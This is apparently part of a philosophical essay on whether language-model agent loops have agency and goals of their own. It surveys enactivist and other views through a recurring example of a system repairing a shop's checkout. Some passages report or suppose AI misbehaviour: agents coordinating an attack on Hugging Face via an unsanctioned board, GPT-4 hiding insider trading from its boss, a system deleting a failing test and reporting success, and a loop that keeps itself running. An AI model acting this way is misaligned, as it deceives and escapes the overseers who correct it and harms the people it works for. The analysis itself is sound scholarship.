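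They also say that a model's own activity does not directly affect it. That is true of a model answering one prompt, but less true of a loop, because notes from Monday can alter what the system does on Tuesday. A note could even cause its own preservation. Suppose the surrounding program deletes any note that the model has not reread for a week, and one note contains the instruction "Read this file first every morning." The note lasts because it causes the model to reread it, much as the robot's circling renewed the records behind its habit. But the programmer could save every note by removing the deletion rule. And if all the notes vanished, the model would run as well as before, though it would have to start its search for the shop's fault again.

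A group of loops does not do much better, because although one loop may start copies of another, every copy runs on hardware that people supply and repair.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the model is not precarious and that its standard comes from outside. Developers train it with a *loss function*, a formula that measures how far its output is from a target. The first argument is better. The loss function explains how the model came to behave as it does, but a purpose can come from outside and still be a system's own. Precariousness concerns the system as it is now, and the shop's checkout could stay broken for years without wearing out the model or the program around it.

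Although Barandiaran and Almendros reserve "purposeful" for behaviour that is guided throughout by a concern for the goal, they do not think a language model's output is aimless. They call language models "purpose-structured" because they reproduce the structure of texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps their output within limits that people recognise as sensible. The meaning of the output is also derived in several steps. A book gets its meaning from its writer, a model's plan gets its meaning from books, and the model's later output draws on the meaning of the plan it follows.

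The evidence on asymmetry is more mixed. A prompt starts the model, and the output then depends only on the text, the model's fixed parameters and any random choice among tokens. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to rolling downhill. But each new token becomes part of the text that determines the next one, so the model partly changes what it is responding to. They accept that memory, plans and tools give it more control over the interaction. A loop that changes the shop's code and then runs the tests has altered the conditions that determine what it will read next, which is close to what the asymmetry condition requires.

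### Premises that have aged

When Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, language models scored far below people on tests of acting on their own. They expected errors to accumulate without supervision, and imagined a system that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy but still puts eggshells in the mixture. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and no mistake can be repaired, a system has about a 50% chance of completing 34 steps and a 13% chance of completing 100. If it catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 82%.

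Systems have since become much better at long tasks. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put the 50% time horizon of the model Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. This means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer time horizons.

Barandiaran and Almendros also wrote that a model never "realises" its mistake unless someone prompts it to look, and they treated this as a sign that it lacks norms. As they note, developers now build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models, so this sign is disappearing. Their conclusion does not depend on it, because the two-lever program also corrected itself, by a standard that anyone could replace by moving the reward.

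Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two ways of deciding whether something is an agent. The architectural approach is to study how the clearest examples of agents work inside, and the behavioural approach is to observe what a system does. METR's measurements are behavioural evidence, while precariousness is architectural. Progress on long tasks can therefore strengthen the case that these systems act and leave the case about their norms unchanged.

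METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board in July to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is hard to describe as something that merely happened to the agents, since they coordinated it among themselves. But even an action nobody assigned may be a means to an end that came from training or instructions. A system that disobeys its makers may still have nothing of its own at stake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also published findings from the investigation, explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Explaining how training produced these tendencies would require other evidence.

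### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models *interlocutor automata*. An automaton carries out complicated operations without help but does not set its own norms. They use "interlocutor" to mean both a conversation partner and a go-between, because the model converses with its users and connects them to the written record it learned from. They describe it as a "library-that-talks".

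Users help create the impression that a language model's words come from someone, much as people can imagine an absent friend's side of an argument. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes that people came to treat sustained, responsive conversation as a sign of a living body that could be harmed, because throughout human evolution only such bodies produced it. She predicts that this response will grow as systems reproduce more signs of a living body, even in users who firmly believe that nobody is there. If she is right, the feeling of talking to someone is poor evidence that a language model is an agent.

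A language model can also affect what its user intends. Suppose the shop owner starts an email with "We are sorry that", and her email program suggests "some orders failed last week. Please accept 10% off your next purchase." She had not thought of a discount, but she likes the idea and keeps it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this *midtended* agency, because it lies between forming an intention in one's head and working one out with a passive tool.

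They explain the difference by describing ordinary writing, in which the words already on the page influence what the writer puts next, and she occasionally stops to correct them. She is central to both processes because each new sentence comes from her. A language model can generate the next sentence from her earlier documents, sometimes before she has decided what she means. Otto accepted an address before writing it in his notebook, whereas the shop owner accepts the offer after reading it.

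Once she accepts the discount, offering it is her purpose. She will pay for it, and she can withdraw it. The model helped come up with the idea, but nothing about the case gives the model a stake in whether customers come back, though the company behind the email program may have one. Someone who accepts a hundred suggestions a day probably considers few of them carefully, so whoever tunes the suggestions can influence what she intends without giving her a reason.

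### Acting on somebody's behalf

Luciano Floridi describes models like ChatGPT as having agency without intelligence. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, he counts a system as an agent if it can act without outside control, even if it understands nothing. The example of the bacterium partly supports his view, because a bacterium seems to act with hardly any intelligence. A system that repairs a shop's website also changes the world, whether or not it knows what a shop is.

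Barandiaran and Almendros reverse the phrase and call language models collective intelligence without agency. They argue that the intelligence comes from the many people who wrote the training texts, and that the model has no norms of its own to act on. Macrine also holds that intelligence and the ability to generate goals vary independently. In her view, language models are very intelligent but generate no goals, while the roundworm *C. elegans* generates its own goals with very little intelligence.

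Floridi's claim about agency is plausible for a model running in a loop if a system can act on norms that others gave it. The claim that such a model lacks intelligence is less plausible than it once was, because it is now hard to say what kind of intelligence is missing from a system that can complete a long stretch of skilled work. Barandiaran and Almendros had already objected that Floridi could not properly justify the claim about intelligence.

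Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would drop the term "AI agent". He gives three differences between organisms and algorithms. An organism makes itself and so has goals of its own. Its physical and symbolic parts are inseparable. It also lives in a "large world" where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, whereas an algorithm has only a "small world" of well-defined data.

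The point about inseparable parts is the strongest of these. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, which is why one program can run on many machines. In a cell, the instructions and the material that carries them out help to produce each other, whereas a program plays no comparable part in making the machine it runs on, however clever its output.

The contrast between worlds fits a model answering one prompt better than it fits the loop. In the loop, an error log can be incomplete, a customer can misreport what happened, and an instruction to "fix it" does not specify what counts as fixed. Jaeger could answer that all of this reaches the model as tokens in a set format, but an animal's world is not small just because everything reaches its brain as nerve impulses.

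Jaeger also argues that whatever an algorithm does, it does for some real agent, such as its programmer. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, likewise deny that current systems have even basic agency, because developers specify the systems' objectives in advance. But a removal man who acts on his customer's behalf is still acting. Wong observes that artificial agents can act even if their agency is parasitic on human agency. So having goals set by someone else counts against acting only if the definition of an agent already requires goals of one's own.

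Jaeger's argument is stronger as a claim about purposes. He does not rule out every artificial agent. He predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory, as would a synthetic protocell.

### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires commitments that an agent takes as its own, and that a system whose states have only derived intentionality cannot have such commitments. He compares a language model to a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it.

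Keshet's argument about sampling concerns the step at which a program picks a token. Suppose that, at one point in the shop's code, the model gives "repair" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" a probability of 0.4. Over ten runs from that point, the program will pick "delete" about four times, although the model is the same in every run. Keshet concludes that this variation is not choice, because randomness does not make anyone the author of what happens.

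He is right about the random draw, but the draw is only the last step. If the program always picked the most probable token, the randomness would disappear, but one could still ask whether the process that produced the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 responds to reasons. Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree that language models are not autonomous agents, point out that human neurons can also be described as probabilistic processes. In their view, the organisation of the processes is what matters.

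Keshet replies that statistical correlations rather than reasons govern the model's output. Part of his evidence is that training teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text and never uses sampling. That is not true of models that developers also train by reinforcement learning, where the model generates several answers and the training favours the better ones. By Butlin's standard, such learning can make a system an agent if the system learns to take early steps for the sake of later reward. Reinforcement learning does not prove that the model grasps reasons, but it means that the output no longer depends only on which words usually follow which.

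He also relies on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that a person would need about 500 million years of 40-hour weeks to do by hand the arithmetic behind one summary by GPT-3, an early large language model. They warn that intuitions about Searle's man may not be reliable at that scale. This makes the argument less persuasive, though it doesn't show that the model understands anything.

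Keshet has better evidence about commitment. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. A loop with lasting notes might detect the conflict and correct one of the statements, but it could do so only because it was instructed to be consistent. Even if Keshet is right that none of this amounts to commitment, his conclusion is about moral responsibility. Acting doesn't require commitment in his sense, since a cat makes no such commitments and still acts when it stalks a bird.

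### Goals that revise themselves

Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, makes a much bolder claim for present systems. *Synthetic teleology* is an engineered capacity to generate and regulate goals through continual self-evaluation. An equation describes how a goal changes:

Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δ, Eₜ)

Gₜ is the system's goal at time t, and Sₜ is what it has found out about its situation. Δ is the gap between the intended result and the actual one, and Eₜ is the set of constraints, such as a budget or safety rules. The function f turns these into the next goal, Gₜ₊₁.

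In Haidemariam's example, someone gives a system the goal of writing a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the databases and finds far too few papers on finance for the planned scope. Given its limits on time and relevance, it changes the goal to a survey of agentic AI with a section on finance. Haidemariam concludes that the system has revised its own objective, not merely found better means to a fixed one. The designers' intentions started the process but cannot fully determine where it leads.

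A small change to the thermostat shows how little the equation requires. Suppose a new rule lowers the setting by one degree whenever the room has been more than two degrees below it for an hour, but never below 16. If the heater can only keep the room at 17 on a cold night, the setting drops from 20 to 19 after an hour. The thermostat has a goal, a reading, a gap and a constraint, and it has revised its goal, even though 19 is no better for it than 20 was.

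Haidemariam could reply that the survey system's revision is far more flexible, since no one listed the possible new goals in advance. But the person who asked for the survey can still judge the revision. If she wanted only papers on finance, the new goal was a mistake. The system seems to have inferred from her request that she wanted a useful survey, and changed a sub-goal to serve that aim.

Haidemariam says that the mechanism is not equivalent to biological viability, and that goals are "intrinsic" only in the sense that the system regulates them as part of its own state. In this account, purposes come from designers, users, constraints and the system's own revisions together. That may be a good description of how goals change in a long project, but all of those goals could still be derived.

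### Degrees of agency

One might avoid the dispute by asking how much agency a system has. Leonard Dung treats agency as a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. John Symons and Syed Abumusab also argue that dimensions and degrees are more useful than a threshold. A threshold could put a model that completes one sentence in the same category as a loop that repairs software for two days, although anyone supervising them needs to know how they differ.

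Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold for agency because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. They say that we rely on machines but can trust agents like ourselves, so a system with only some of the features of agency still needs safeguards. This argument is not convincing as it stands, because agents can need safeguards too. Their own example of an agent is a cat that pushes mugs off tables, and her owner responds by moving the mugs.

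Their threshold requires that a system's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, what it can do, and what its surroundings allow. They found that the language models of the time did not qualify, but thought that added memory and specialised modules might change this. They also say that single-celled organisms are not agents in this sense, because a cell's reactions seem to depend on its kind and not on its experience. A language-model loop with a long memory might therefore pass their test while a bacterium fails it, which is the reverse of the enactivist result.

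A profile can accommodate both results by scoring the loop high on learning and the bacterium high on self-maintenance. But the total of a system's scores wouldn't show whose purposes it acts on, because a loop could plan further ahead every year and still depend on people for all its goals.

### One goal through four layers

The shop owner's request is only one of the sources of what the system does. Here are four layers, with invented details.

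| Layer | Standard it supplies | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Write answers that people rate highly and code that passes tests | The model's developer, by retraining it |
| Standing instructions | Never open customers' payment records | The company that offers the service |
| Request | Fix the checkout | The shop owner |
| Sub-goals | Reproduce an order that failed | The system, if another route looks better |

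The system finds its sub-goals for itself. Suppose it discovers that the failed orders all came from people with accents in their names, and sets out to place a test order as "Zoé". Nobody asked for this order, but the sub-goal still depends on what the owner wants. If she wrote that she had closed the shop, there would be no point in placing the order.

The request and the standing instructions are more obviously derived, since they are other people's written wishes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that assigning an objective to a character in a prompt does not make it the model's own. He discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider's tip and then hid this from its fictional boss. The experimenters had supplied the role and the pressure to perform, much as someone might give a person a misleading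 script to read aloud.

Asking the system about its goals may not reveal them. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model must secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the program always selects the most probable token until then, the model is in the same state in every game. If it then samples at random when someone asks for the number, the model may answer 7 in one game and 3 in another. The different answers cannot reflect different choices it had already made. Likewise, if the repair system later explains why it changed a line of code, it may have come up with the reason only after making the change.

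Training is the most promising source of a norm that is no longer derived. Formosa and colleagues say that current systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed their "values" and they cannot critically revise them. The comparison is only partial, because an oppressed person has needs that may conflict with the imposed values and give her a reason to rebel. It is unclear what the corresponding needs of a language model would be.

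But training can produce a goal that nobody wanted. Suppose the developer wanted code that worked, and so rewarded code that passed its tests. When one of the shop's tests keeps failing, the system deletes it and reports that all the remaining tests pass. This fails the owner, who wanted a working checkout, the company, which wanted a satisfied customer, and the developer, who wanted honest repairs. Yet if someone blocks the system from deleting the test, it may find another way to get a clean report, which would suggest that it is aiming for a clean report.

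This goal does not depend on anyone's present aims and would persist even if all three of them objected. It is also more than an observer's description, because one can test for it by changing which actions lead to a clean report. Butlin could say that the goal is the system's own, since learning put it there. The system would then have a goal that is no longer derived, in the sense of depending on others' aims.

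An enactivist would answer that the system still doesn't need a clean report, because it doesn't deteriorate if the test keeps failing. Retraining it to leave tests alone wouldn't make it worse off either, whereas a bacterium altered to avoid sugar might starve. So a system can pursue a goal that no longer serves other people and still have nothing at stake. Whether such a goal is the system's own depends on whether one requires a stake.

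A system that had to earn the money to keep itself running would be a harder case. Suppose a loop takes on repair jobs, uses the fees to rent the computers it runs on, and stops running if it cannot pay. Its work would then help to keep it going, and a shortage of customers could threaten it whatever its developer wanted. This threat is like the rule that deletes the two-lever program after ten turns without a reward, because the owner of the computers could remove it by waiving the rent. But the system also resembles the guardian searching for ore, since it would have to keep finding something it needs. It differs from the guardian mainly in that people would still make and replace all its hardware. A person who buys bread depends on other people's work too, but her body turns the bread into muscle and blood, while the system's fees would only pay somebody else to maintain the machines.
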